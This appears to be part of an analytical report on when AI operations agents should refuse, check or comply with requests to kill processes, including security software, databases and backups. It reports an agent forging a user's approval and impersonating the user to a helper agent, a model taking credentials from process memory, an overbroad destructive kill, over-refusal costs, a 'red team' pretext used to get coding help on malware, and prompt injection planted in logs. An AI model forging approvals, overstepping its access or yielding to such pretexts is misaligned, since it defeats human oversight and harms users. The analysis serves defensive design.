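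Claude Code's permission rules and auto mode provide some of these controls. But Anthropic has seen its own agents interfere with approvals. In one case, Fable 5.1 passed a check that required the user's explicit approval for a destructive operation by quoting words the user had never written. In another, a helper agent declined to post a code review because a message from another agent wasn't the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new helper, claimed to be the user, and told it not to ask for confirmation, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

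Such cases were very rare, but they show that an approval is worth little if the agent can write it. The approver should record the approval in a separate system, under their own login, and the program that runs the command should check that record. Roles should also be enforced from outside the model. When Anthropic tested its models on tasks that began with a login screen and gave them no password, all of them tried to find or guess a way in, every time. Restricting an account's permissions is safer than instructing the agent to stay within certain limits.

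Approvals also take time. If a cryptominer takes over a server at three in the morning, an agent that has to wait for a manager may leave it running for hours. A company can reduce this delay by deciding beforehand which actions the agent may take alone in an emergency, for example freezing an unknown process but not stopping a backup service. People who receive too many approval requests may also stop reading them, so a company should require approval only for actions that could do real damage.

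### Splitting up the task

An attacker can evade rules about content by dividing the work among separate requests. Request D is request C repeated for every server on a list, and an attacker who sends each one in a separate conversation gets the lower rating every time. The GTG-1002 spies used the same method on a larger scale. Linder and colleagues accept this criticism. They call rating single requests necessary but not sufficient, and say developers also need to track the combined effect of a series of requests.

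A company can do that more easily than a developer when the agent works on the company's own servers. Every command passes through systems the company controls, so it can count how many servers have lost a backup service in the past hour across all conversations. A limit of three, for example, would interrupt D after the third server, however the attacker phrased the requests. This only works for commands that go through the agent. It also doesn't catch someone who asks a model for parts of an attack tool in separate chats and assembles them elsewhere, so the developer has to watch for that.

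### Small teams and stolen accounts

The complaint that verification favours large organisations is fair for offensive work. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires background checks and company-controlled devices. An in-house team also needs evidence of an established security programme, such as a recognised audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. A small testing firm can qualify without that evidence, but it needs two certified testers and a year in business. Users who reach Claude through another product may have fewer options. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, the company says access is open to Enterprise teams but not to individual plans.

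This complaint is weaker when applied to repairs. Individuals can apply for the tiers that cover incident response, and Anthropic accepts applications from those on its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI also invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical infrastructure organisations to apply for subsidised access, though its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* does not guarantee funding or approval. The people most likely to be left without access are those without acceptable identity documents, those on free plans, and those whom a reviewer rejects by mistake. In July, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants, and it now lets people reapply after seven days.

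Stolen accounts are a more serious problem, because a thief who takes over a verified account also gets its looser safeguards. The programmes' security rules reduce this risk. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. They would have lost access much sooner if the key had expired after seven days, unless they could steal its replacement. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic no longer allows Defense Access customers to use long-lived keys, and it requires phishing-resistant login. It also requires most of these customers to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

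None of this stops an intruder who controls an administrator's computer while the administrator is logged in. On Anthropic's Team plans, approval covers every user, so the intruder could use any employee's computer. The company's own checks matter most in that situation. Although the intruder has the right name and permissions, a second person still has to agree before the agent stops the backups on every server.

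## Whether a refusal stops an attacker

A refusal prevents harm only if it stops the attacker, delays him or limits the damage. Critics of refusals think that refusing to end a process prevents almost no harm, because an attacker with the necessary rights can end it himself. Advocates of caution can reply that an agent may have access or skill that the attacker lacks.

Refusing has a lower expected loss than complying when the share of requests that are hostile exceeds C ÷ (C + H), where C is the loss from a wrong refusal and H is the loss from wrongly complying. H depends on how much the agent's help improves the attacker's chances. If a successful attack causes a loss of L, and compliance raises the chance of success by d, then H is d × L. Suppose L is a thousand times C. If the attack succeeds with the agent's help and fails without it, d is 1 and the threshold is about one request in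 a thousand, as before. If compliance raises the chance only from 90% to 91%, d is 0.01 and the threshold is about 9%, nearly a hundred times higher. Nobody has measured d for requests to end a process, so any estimate has to be based on how operating systems and attackers work.

### What an administrator can do without an agent

An attacker who controls an administrator's account can usually end an ordinary process with one command, and Microsoft publishes the instructions. If an agent refuses request A or C, the attacker can type the command himself, with a delay of perhaps a minute. Letting only administrators control an ordinary service, as Raymond Chen's customer had presumably done, doesn't protect it from an attacker logged in as an administrator.

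Ransomware attackers are also unlikely to give up after a refusal. According to ESET, phishing emails and common malware stop once a security product neutralises them, but people direct ransomware intrusions and adapt when a tool fails. ESET therefore argues that detecting one step helps only if defenders respond immediately and decisively. A refusal probably helps even less if it alerts nobody.

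The attackers who now use built-in commands against security software are mostly low-skilled. This supports the critics, since more skilled attackers have better methods. It also suggests that a refusal might stop someone who has stolen a password but doesn't know what to type. But that person can look the command up, or ask a chatbot how to stop a Windows service without mentioning whose it is.

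### Why ordinary commands fail against security software

In request B, Windows may block the command whatever the AI agent decides, because a vendor can register its anti-malware service as protected. The vendor does this by installing a driver that loads early in startup and identifies the vendor's signing certificate. According to Microsoft, the service-control tool accepts only a few commands for a protected service, such as starting it or querying its settings, and cannot stop it. Unprotected programs also cannot change the service's configuration, so the service must switch off its own protection before the vendor's uninstaller can remove the service.

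Tamper protection is a wider set of safeguards vendors build around their products. In Microsoft Defender, it keeps settings such as real-time monitoring turned on. Microsoft's *Protect security settings with tamper protection* warns that a blocked change may appear to succeed, so an agent could report that it had disabled the antivirus when nothing had changed. Tamper protection should stop the Gentlemen's encryptor from turning off real-time monitoring, but it doesn't cover the list of files that Defender ignores unless a company manages the computer in a particular way.

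How much a product protects itself depends on the operating system. Microsoft and Elastic both publish lists:

| System | Microsoft Defender for Endpoint | Elastic Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Guards against ending or suspending its processes and stopping its services | Even administrators cannot end it, on listed versions |
| macOS | Guards against ending or suspending its processes | Even administrators cannot end it, on listed versions |
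| Linux | Not listed | No self-protection |

Elastic lets administrators stop the service of a companion program, the Elastic Agent, so the same user may be able to stop one part of a product but not another.

These protections can fail against a determined administrator. Elastic's tamper protection requires a token from the management console before anyone can uninstall the product, but Elastic describes this as one layer of defence. It warns that administrators can alter key system files or replace the operating system, and advises companies not to give administrator rights to people who might sabotage the software.

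Vulnerable-driver attacks need separate controls, because a computer has to block the driver before the attacker loads it. Microsoft updates its main blocklist with each major release of Windows, typically once or twice a year, and a separate blocking rule more often. Even those more frequent updates may lag behind a gang like the Gentlemen, which adopts new driver exploits within days.

### What this means for request B

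On a Windows computer with these protections working, `taskkill` fails against the EDR agent, so an AI agent prevents nothing by refusing to run it. An attempt might even help the defenders, because Defender raises an alert when it detects someone trying to stop its sensor, and Microsoft says such attempts typically indicate a larger attack. If the AI agent refuses without telling anyone, the security team may get no warning. This is a reason to report the request, but it doesn't justify running the command, because the command would work if the protection happened to be off.

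On Linux, the command may well succeed if it runs as root. An attacker who already has root access gains almost nothing from the AI agent's help, but one who doesn't gains a great deal if the agent runs as root.

If `taskkill` fails, the AI agent's next step matters more than the failed command. Someone with a suitable role, such as Security Administrator, can turn off tamper protection for the whole organisation in Microsoft's Defender portal, unless the company manages the setting through another Microsoft service. Administrators can also suspend it on one device for troubleshooting, and Defender restores the protected settings afterwards. An AI agent with one of these roles could expose every computer in the company with a single change, so it warrants much stricter controls than an agent with only a command line.

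### When the agent has access that the user lacks

Companies often give operations agents access that their users lack, whereas the critics assume that whoever gives the order could carry it out himself. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud systems, has its own account. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two levels of access: Reader, for diagnosis, and Privileged, which lets the agent make approved changes across whole groups of cloud resources. An engineer may therefore be talking to an agent that can change a payroll database his own account can't touch.

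Security people call the resulting risk the confused deputy problem. The training organisation SANS says it arises when someone who lacks permission to do something gets a more privileged party to do it for them, and that AI agents may be the most dangerous example yet in companies' cloud systems.

Refusing can have a large effect here, because an attacker who has stolen a junior engineer's password may have no way to stop the database except through the agent. But Microsoft uses the server to enforce permissions rather than relying on the model to refuse. A standard user can ask for a fix and the agent drafts a plan, but it can't carry out the plan until someone with the administrator role approves, even if the user's screen shows a button that seems to allow the action. An agent with Reader access has to temporarily use an administrator's permissions to make a change. In separate guidance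 for developers, Microsoft advises against using an agent's own account to bypass limits on what the user is allowed to do.

The model's judgement matters more when a company lets an agent act without human approval. Customers of Azure SRE Agent choose, for each response plan and scheduled task, whether it needs approval before acting. An agent that responds to alerts at night may be acting without a request from a person, and an attacker may have written part of the alert. If the agent also has broad access and doesn't need approval, the model's refusal could be the last safeguard against an attacker using that text to get a service stopped.

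The number of machines matters for the same reason. An attacker with administrator rights on five hundred servers can write a short script to stop their databases, so the agent only saves him a few minutes. If he has rights on just one, he can't reach the other 499 without the agent. So agreeing to request D causes much more counterfactual harm than agreeing to C only when the agent has wider access than the attacker.

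### When the agent has skill that the user lacks

Ending a process takes almost no skill, but building a reusable tool that can end protected security software takes more. Attackers who adapt published tools leave the driver exploit unchanged because, according to ESET, changing it requires deep technical knowledge. But ESET knows of no public demonstration behind 24 of the 54 vulnerable-driver tools it tracks, and thinks their developers wrote them from scratch, taking only inspiration from existing exploit code. A capable model could help both with adapting published tools and with writing new ones.

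ESET thinks AI probably helped write one of the EDR killers that the Warlock gang used. Part of the code prints a list of "possible fixes", as AI-written programs often do. The tool also tries the names of several unrelated, commonly abused drivers until it finds one that works, instead of exploiting one particular driver. ESET cautions that proving AI's involvement is often "practically impossible", because no reliable marker separates AI-written code from human work and attackers can edit or disguise the code.

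Even if ESET is right, Warlock is a weak example of AI giving attackers skills they lacked. The gang has abused at least nine drivers, including some for which ESET knows of no published exploit, so it could evidently build such tools already. ESET doesn't name the model. If it was one that people can download and run themselves, no hosted service had a chance to refuse.

Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a clearer case. Sophos links it to known ransomware and data theft. The attacker used the coding program Cursor and several AI agents, one of them running Claude Opus 4.5, to build malware and test whether it could get past security products. The test lab had one virtual machine with Sophos's software, one with CrowdStrike's, and one with neither for comparison. The agents read published security research, picked out techniques and tried to reproduce them, producing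 nearly 80 modules. After many early failures, the agents reported almost universal success, but Sophos found that the recorded test results didn't necessarily support this.

Sophos thinks the attacker probably called the project a "red team" exercise, meaning an authorised mock attack, to get around Claude's safeguards. If so, he expected Claude to refuse an honest request but still wanted its help. People reviewed the work and directed each round of testing, so the agents sped up the work of an attacker who was already skilled. The tools were meant to evade security software, which is a broader aim than killing its processes.

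There is less evidence that this kind of help changes what happens to victims. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 on its customers' computers. Several of the 12 were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that researchers think was partly written by AI. FunkSec turns off Microsoft's antivirus and deletes the snapshots used for recovery. Unit 42 says its parent company's security product raised an alert for every version that ran. But the data from customers' computers end in June 2025, and much of the collection was research code that nobody had used in an attack.

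The security company Arctic Wolf is more worried. In the year to February 2026, its researchers found more than 22,000 files in malware collections that matched detection rules for AI involvement. They concluded that AI had let people who couldn't previously build working malware do so. But a file's presence in a collection doesn't show that anyone used it in an attack. Sophos staff tagged 86 of their cases from the year to June 2026 for AI involvement, and a review confirmed 34 as real hostile use. So refusing to write attack tools probably denies some people help they need, though nobody has shown how many attacks that prevents.

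### Switching to another model

If one model refuses to help an attacker, the attacker can try another. Cisco Talos uses this point in its case against safeguards. It also says that state-sponsored attackers whom developers had banned switched to models they ran themselves, but it cites no source. How much attackers would lose by switching depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones.

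*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that two leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technical person with little security knowledge to those that need an expert, and simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

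GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as models released four months earlier, and got as far through the network as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest models even when it came out, so the headline range slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek was.

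Neither model's safeguards hindered AISI much. DeepSeek sometimes refused, mainly when asked to reverse-engineer programs, but it complied after AISI repeated the request a few times. Price is no obstacle either. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

This suggests that when a leading model refuses to help build an attack tool, the refusal may delay a capable attacker by months rather than stop him for good. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use the time. Refusing to help end a process would not cause this delay, because much older and weaker models can write a `taskkill` command.

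AISI measured what models can do. It didn't study whether attackers switch models after a refusal, or how many give up. Its simulated networks had no active defenders or security software, so the results don't show how well open models would help someone disable an EDR product. They also don't predict when open models will catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose abilities jumped sharply in April 2026. The Decoder reported on a newer joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, in which Kimi K3 helped with exploits without objecting. It beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks, so refusals by the strongest hosted models can still keep attackers from getting better help than open models offer.

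If an agent inside the victim's company refuses, the attacker can't get the same access by switching to another model. An attacker can download GLM-5.2 and ask it how to stop a database, but the downloaded model won't have permission to stop that company's database.

### Which requests a refusal could prevent

What a refusal prevents depends mostly on the attacker's own rights:

| Request | He already has the rights to do it | He can instruct the agent but lacks its rights |
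|---|---|---|
| A: end an unknown program using all the CPU | Almost nothing | Usually a small loss, such as an interrupted report |
| B: end the EDR agent | Almost nothing, since he can try the same command | Loss of monitoring, if the software is unprotected or the agent can switch off its protection |
| C: stop the database and backups on one server | About a minute's delay | An outage on that server |
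| D: stop them on every server | A few minutes' delay | An outage across the company |

Most documented ransomware attacks belong in the middle column, because by the time attackers want to kill a process, they usually have high privileges and seldom need an agent to do it. The right-hand column is based more on how companies set up their agents than on known attacks.

An attacker in the right-hand column probably can't encrypt the database's files either, unless he can get the agent to do that too. Stopping the database would then hurt the company mainly through the outage. One server's outage is usually short, so a refusal could plausibly prevent serious harm only for request D, and for request B on an unprotected machine or with console access. In those cases, checking the requester's own permissions or requiring a second person's approval would stop the same attacker without turning away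 an administrator who has the right to give the order.

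## Whether an agent can tell repair from sabotage, and what mistakes cost

An agent that could reliably tell an honest administrator's request from an attacker's would rarely need to refuse. An agent with a command line can learn a lot about a process in a few seconds without changing anything. But those facts don't establish why someone wants to kill the process, and when researchers gave AI models similar evidence, the models often mistook ordinary activity for an attack.

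### What an agent can check

| Check | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Path and signature of the program's file | Whether it runs from its usual folder, and who published it | A signed program can run a malicious script, and many in-house tools have no signature |
| Parent process | What started it | If the parent exits on Linux, another process, often systemd, takes its place in the record |
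| Owner | Which account it runs under | Attackers use stolen accounts |
| Network connections | Which computers it contacts | Malware and ordinary software both use encrypted web connections |
| Dependent services | What else would stop | The operating system doesn't know which programs on other machines need this one |
| Number of machines | How far the command reaches | One login server can matter more than a hundred test machines |
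| Maintenance tickets | Whether somebody planned the work | Emergencies have no ticket, and an intruder may be able to file one |

A process's name is the weakest clue to what it is. Windows runs many copies of `svchost.exe`, which hosts background services, and malware often uses the same name. The genuine file is in the System32 folder, so checking the path catches imitations that run from other folders. A valid signature is harder to fake, but it only shows who published the file. PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting tool, has the same signature whether it is running a nightly backup or an attacker's script.

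The parent process and network traffic give more evidence of what a program is doing, but two very different programs can look the same. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents that employees run without permission. The researchers tested it partly on "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the AI agents, started the same processes and made the same connections with the same timing. The only difference was that the twins contacted ordinary web services, such as an index of Python software, instead of a language model.

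Correctly identifying a process's ancestor can still be unhelpful. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, an AI coding agent was running the tests, and in a first run the detector attributed a program under test to that agent. The agent was the program's ancestor, but the researchers wanted to know which test had started it. A similar confusion could arise if an AI agent repairs a server by running a crashed service's program directly, because the service will then appear to be the agent's own work.

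A process number can also go out of date. Operating systems reuse the numbers, so if process 4312 exits while an agent is investigating, an unrelated program may take its number. Just before running the kill command, the agent should check that the number still belongs to the process it means to end.

The suspicious process in request B is the EDR agent, whose behaviour is especially misleading because, like spyware, it watches other programs and reports to a remote server. An AI agent that judged the process by behaviour alone might kill it in good faith. The vendor's signature and the installation folder are much better evidence and take seconds to find.

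For requests C and D, to stop databases and backups, the agent can use the same checks to prove that MSSQLSERVER is the company's real database, but not to find out whether anyone authorised the stop. It needs a ticket or a colleague's confirmation to establish that.

### How models judge the evidence

Nobody has tested how well an agent decides which processes to end, but two studies of related security work suggest where it would go wrong. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five models from 2025 detailed records of what processes had done on Windows and Linux machines. One task was to say whether an excerpt showed an attack.

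On records from a large public dataset, every model detected all five attacks. The models also flagged between 8% and 80% of the 145 harmless excerpts, with GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini at the low end and two Gemini models at the high end. A model got credit for detecting an attack if it flagged any part of the record, so one that flagged everything would also have received a perfect detection score.

Some models did better on records the researchers made themselves. Llama 4 Maverick detected all five attacks in these records with no false alarms. GPT-5 mini also raised no false alarms, but it missed three of the attacks. Each set contained only five attacks, so different examples could easily change these scores.

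Nineteen of the false alarms fooled at least four of the five models, so the researchers read the models' explanations for them. In 18 cases the models relied heavily on the names of processes, scripts or scheduled tasks. In 17 they cited the order of events, including which process had started which. One harmless scheduled task, named "clear_logs", ran a file called DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat, and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the task's name "the most damning evidence".

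Judging scripts by their names is a poor habit for an agent that ends processes, because administrators give their scripts blunt names that can sound malicious, and an attacker can pick a name that sounds harmless. Anand and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to evade a model, so their results don't show how often a harmless-sounding name would deceive one.

The researchers thought that four of the 19 common false alarms, including disabling system integrity checks and changing Outlook's spam settings, would be hard for anyone to classify without outside information. A better model working from the same records wouldn't necessarily do better on these.

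The models tended to make different mistakes, and about 350 false alarms came from only one or two of them. Anand and colleagues suggest combining several models to reduce false alarms. An agent could easily ask another developer's model for a second opinion before ending an important process, but nobody has tested this on process termination.

The second study, *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), let models act on what they found. It put four models in charge of responding to simulated break-ins, with 40 episodes for each. In every episode, an attacker sent a phishing email, used stolen credentials, moved to other machines and tried to steal data. The model could search logs and read emails and alerts. It could also contain the attack by isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting a user's account. It had 15 steps, and the attacker kept going while it worked.

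| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Containment actions that followed a check of trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against things unrelated to it. Barnes concludes that the models lacked restraint, not the ability to detect attacks, and describes Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated because it waited longer and made fewer mistakes. The table only partly supports this, since Sonnet contained something wrongly in 72% of the episodes in which it acted, about the same as DeepSeek and Gemini. It seems to have avoided mistakes mainly by acting less often, and the scoring didn't penalise a model for letting the attacker continue.

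The instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Every episode also contained a real attack, so the study doesn't show what the models would do without one. Newer models may do better. Still, the study suggests that a model with permission to contain a threat may be more likely to act too soon than to hold back, which is a different problem from the one in most arguments about refusals.

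Attackers can exploit this. Barnes planted instructions in the emails and logs. When the instructions were written to fit the situation, the models acted on them in 15–25% of cases. Crude attempts to override the models' instructions rarely worked.

### Steps short of killing

An agent that is unsure has several options besides killing the process and refusing to touch it.

Suspending an unknown program is the best alternative to killing it, because suspension stops a cryptominer or an encryptor and the agent can undo it. But a suspended database stops responding to its users, much as if it had crashed. Suspension also isn't a compromise in request B, because an EDR agent provides no protection while suspended.

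Isolating a machine means cutting it off from the network, usually while leaving a link to the security console. This stops an intruder from spreading or copying out more data. But an encryptor that is already running can keep encrypting the local disk. Isolating a server that takes payments also causes an outage, which is why Barnes penalised wrong containment.

Saving a process's memory preserves evidence that disappears when the process ends, such as the addresses it contacted, the commands it received or an encryption key. The copy also contains any passwords the process was handling. During internal use at Anthropic, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April 2026, inspected the memory of running processes and obtained credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. It would be safer to give the agent a tool that saves the memory where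 only investigators can read it.

Asking a person is usually the easiest option, provided the question reaches the right person. An intruder who has taken over an administrator's account can answer messages sent to it, so the agent should ask someone else or contact the administrator through a separate channel.

A joint advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts tells organisations to collect artifacts, logs and data before they intervene, and then to act without alerting the intruder. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, the advisory's list of common mistakes includes intervening before responders can protect and recover data, and treating the symptoms of a break-in instead of its cause. The advisory also warns against discussing the response over the network under investigation. SecurityWeek,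 a news site, reports that the advisory counts immediate action on compromised systems as a mistake because it may alert the attacker.

Killing a suspicious process can involve all of these mistakes. It erases the process's memory, the intruder notices that the program has stopped, and whatever started the program may start it again.

The advice suits an intruder who has been quietly reading email for weeks. It suits an encryptor much less well, because every minute spent collecting evidence costs more files. Suspending the encryptor largely resolves the conflict, since it stops the damage and keeps the memory. A reasonable set of first steps would be:

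| What the agent finds | What to do first |
|---|---|
| An unknown program using all the CPU, with no sign of an intruder | Look it up, suspend it if the server is struggling, and ask its owner |
| A hidden program that gives someone remote access | Leave it running, preserve the evidence and alert the responders |
| A program encrypting files | Suspend it at once, then isolate the machine and save the memory |
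| The EDR agent | Leave it running and report the request |

### What delay costs

A cryptominer does its damage slowly. If one completely takes over a server that a company rents for $2 an hour, waiting eight hours for an administrator to wake up wastes $16, or $800 across fifty such servers. An outage caused by the overloaded servers could cost much more, and so could an attacker who uses the company's cloud account to rent new machines. Killing one process wouldn't stop those new machines, which limits how much a fast kill helps.

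The agent may have only minutes to stop ransomware, depending on the hardware, the amount of data and how much of each file the attackers encrypt. At 500 megabytes a second, an invented but plausible speed, encrypting an entire one-terabyte database file would take about 33 minutes. The Gentlemen gang's default setting encrypts about 27% of a large file, which would take nine minutes, and the gang's fastest setting would take less than 20 seconds. Encrypting a whole company's data would take longer, but the first important database could be lost before anyone reads a request for approval.

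Alarms may not arrive in time either. Splunk's rule for stopped backup and security services runs once an hour by default and looks at events between 10 and 70 minutes old. With that default, an encryptor working at the invented speed would finish encrypting the database before the earliest possible alert. A company can run the rule more often, but the rule only detects services that have already stopped. An agent that checks a suspicious request before stopping them may prevent the damage.

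This speed makes both mistakes more harmful: helping an attacker, and refusing an honest administrator who has spotted the encryptor and wants it stopped.

### What a wrong kill costs

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that a researcher asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation, which was running on a shared server and had stopped producing useful results. The model took down all similar evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic calls the evaluations costly but doesn't say how much work the researchers lost or what command the model ran.

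Nobody in this case was malicious. The researcher had a good reason to end the evaluation and the model understood the request, so neither a safety classifier nor a check on the researcher's identity would have helped. The model's mistake was the scope of its command, which it could have caught by first listing everything the command would end and checking who owned each item. Narrower permissions would also have contained the damage, since the model evidently had wider access than this job required.

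Anthropic says it saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use of Mythos Preview, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. It describes the model as its best-aligned so far but probably also its riskiest, partly because people trust a more capable model with more access and watch it less closely. An agent that rarely makes mistakes can therefore still make a very damaging one.

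According to Anthropic, the final version took destructive actions in 0.3% of test cases and was "ineffective" in a further 0.5%, meaning that it gave up without looking hard enough for a safe solution. *Overview*, a wiki page about the system card, wrongly gives the rate of destructive actions as 0.8%. It apparently added the two figures, although the ineffective cases are closer to excessive caution than to sabotage.

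Neither figure predicts what would happen on a real server. The test put the model partway through a task that was hard to finish without side effects, under time pressure and with no human to consult. Another model made up the output of every command. Most administrators' requests put less pressure on a model to cause side effects, so the real rate could be lower. But the worst incidents happened in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic admits are hard to imitate in its automated tests.

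Another Anthropic test comes closer to measuring wrongful kills. The company took real Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files or killing jobs without explicit permission, and cut each session off just before the destructive action. It then had Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6 choose the next action. Both models usually avoided the destructive action. Mythos Preview took it less often than Opus 4.6, though the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions the test used. Anthropic doesn't report results for killing jobs separately from those for other kinds of damage.

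In experiments on an earlier version, the model was also less likely to take a destructive action when it reasoned about it first. This supports making an agent stop and investigate before it ends anything important, even when the user is certainly honest. Anthropic urged the partners who received Mythos Preview not to use it where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse.

### A worked example

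All the dollar amounts and probabilities below are invented, and they show only how to compare complying, checking and refusing.

As before, p is the chance that a request is malicious. Suppose a successful attack costs the company $5 million, and let u be the share of that loss the agent would have prevented by refusing. If u is 0.05, complying with a malicious request costs $250,000 on average. Suppose also that refusing an honest user costs $500, and that a check that always shows whether a request is malicious costs $50 in staff time and delay.

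The expected losses are then:

- complying: p × u × $5 million
- refusing: (1 − p) × $500
- checking: $50, whoever is asking

| Request | Chance of malice | Comply | Check | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: end an unknown program using all the CPU | 0.0001 | $25 | $50 | About $500 |
| B: end the EDR agent | 0.2 | $50,000 | $50 | $400 |

The agent should comply with A without checking, because even a perfect check would add more expected loss than it removes. It should check B. Refusing never gives the lowest expected loss here, and it would beat a perfect check only if more than 90% of requests were malicious.

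Looking up the target process can greatly change the odds that a request to kill it is malicious. Suppose one in a thousand requests to kill a suspicious process is malicious. If half of the malicious requests target the EDR agent, but only one in 500 of the honest ones does, then about one in five requests to kill the EDR agent is malicious, as shown in the table.

Changing p and u changes the loss from complying:

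| Chance of malice | u = 0.001 | u = 0.05 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $0.50 | $25 | $500 |
| 0.001 | $5 | $250 | $5,000 |
| 0.2 | $1,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |

Complying is cheapest where the figure is below $50, and the perfect check is cheapest everywhere else. The left-hand column is closest to an attacker who already has administrator rights, and the right-hand column describes one who can't do the harm without the agent. In the right-hand column, a check is justified even for request A if the full $5 million is still at stake, but it rarely would be for a single unknown program.

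An emergency has the opposite effect. Suppose an administrator wants to stop a program that is encrypting files, the chance that he is an impostor is 1%, and each minute of delay costs $10,000 if he is honest. A five-minute check has an expected cost of nearly $50,000, compared with $2,500 for complying immediately. The agent should act at once, preferably by suspending the program, because it can resume it if the administrator turns out to be lying.

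The comparison depends most on the assumption that the check is perfect, and real checks make mistakes. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes an automatic check on what software engineering agents ask the operating system to do. In tests, 36 of 340 attacks succeeded despite the check, and it wrongly denied something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls. Those rates come from a different task, but they can illustrate how much errors matter. With the same error rates, a $50 check would have an expected cost of about $5,360 for request B, mostly from the attackers it missed, compared with $400 for refusing.

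A check at that price would do better than refusal in request B only if it missed fewer than 0.7% of malicious requests, even assuming it never stopped an honest user. A model reading logs is unlikely to be that reliable, especially if the attacker can write to the logs. A phone call to a second administrator might be reliable enough, provided the attacker can't answer it.

Refusing is therefore better when the likely harm is large and no trustworthy check is available. This may be true when an AI agent is asked to end the EDR process at three in the morning, nobody answers, and an intruder could have written the only ticket. If the request is to end a runaway report, the lack of a check hardly matters, because complying still costs $25 and refusing costs about $500.
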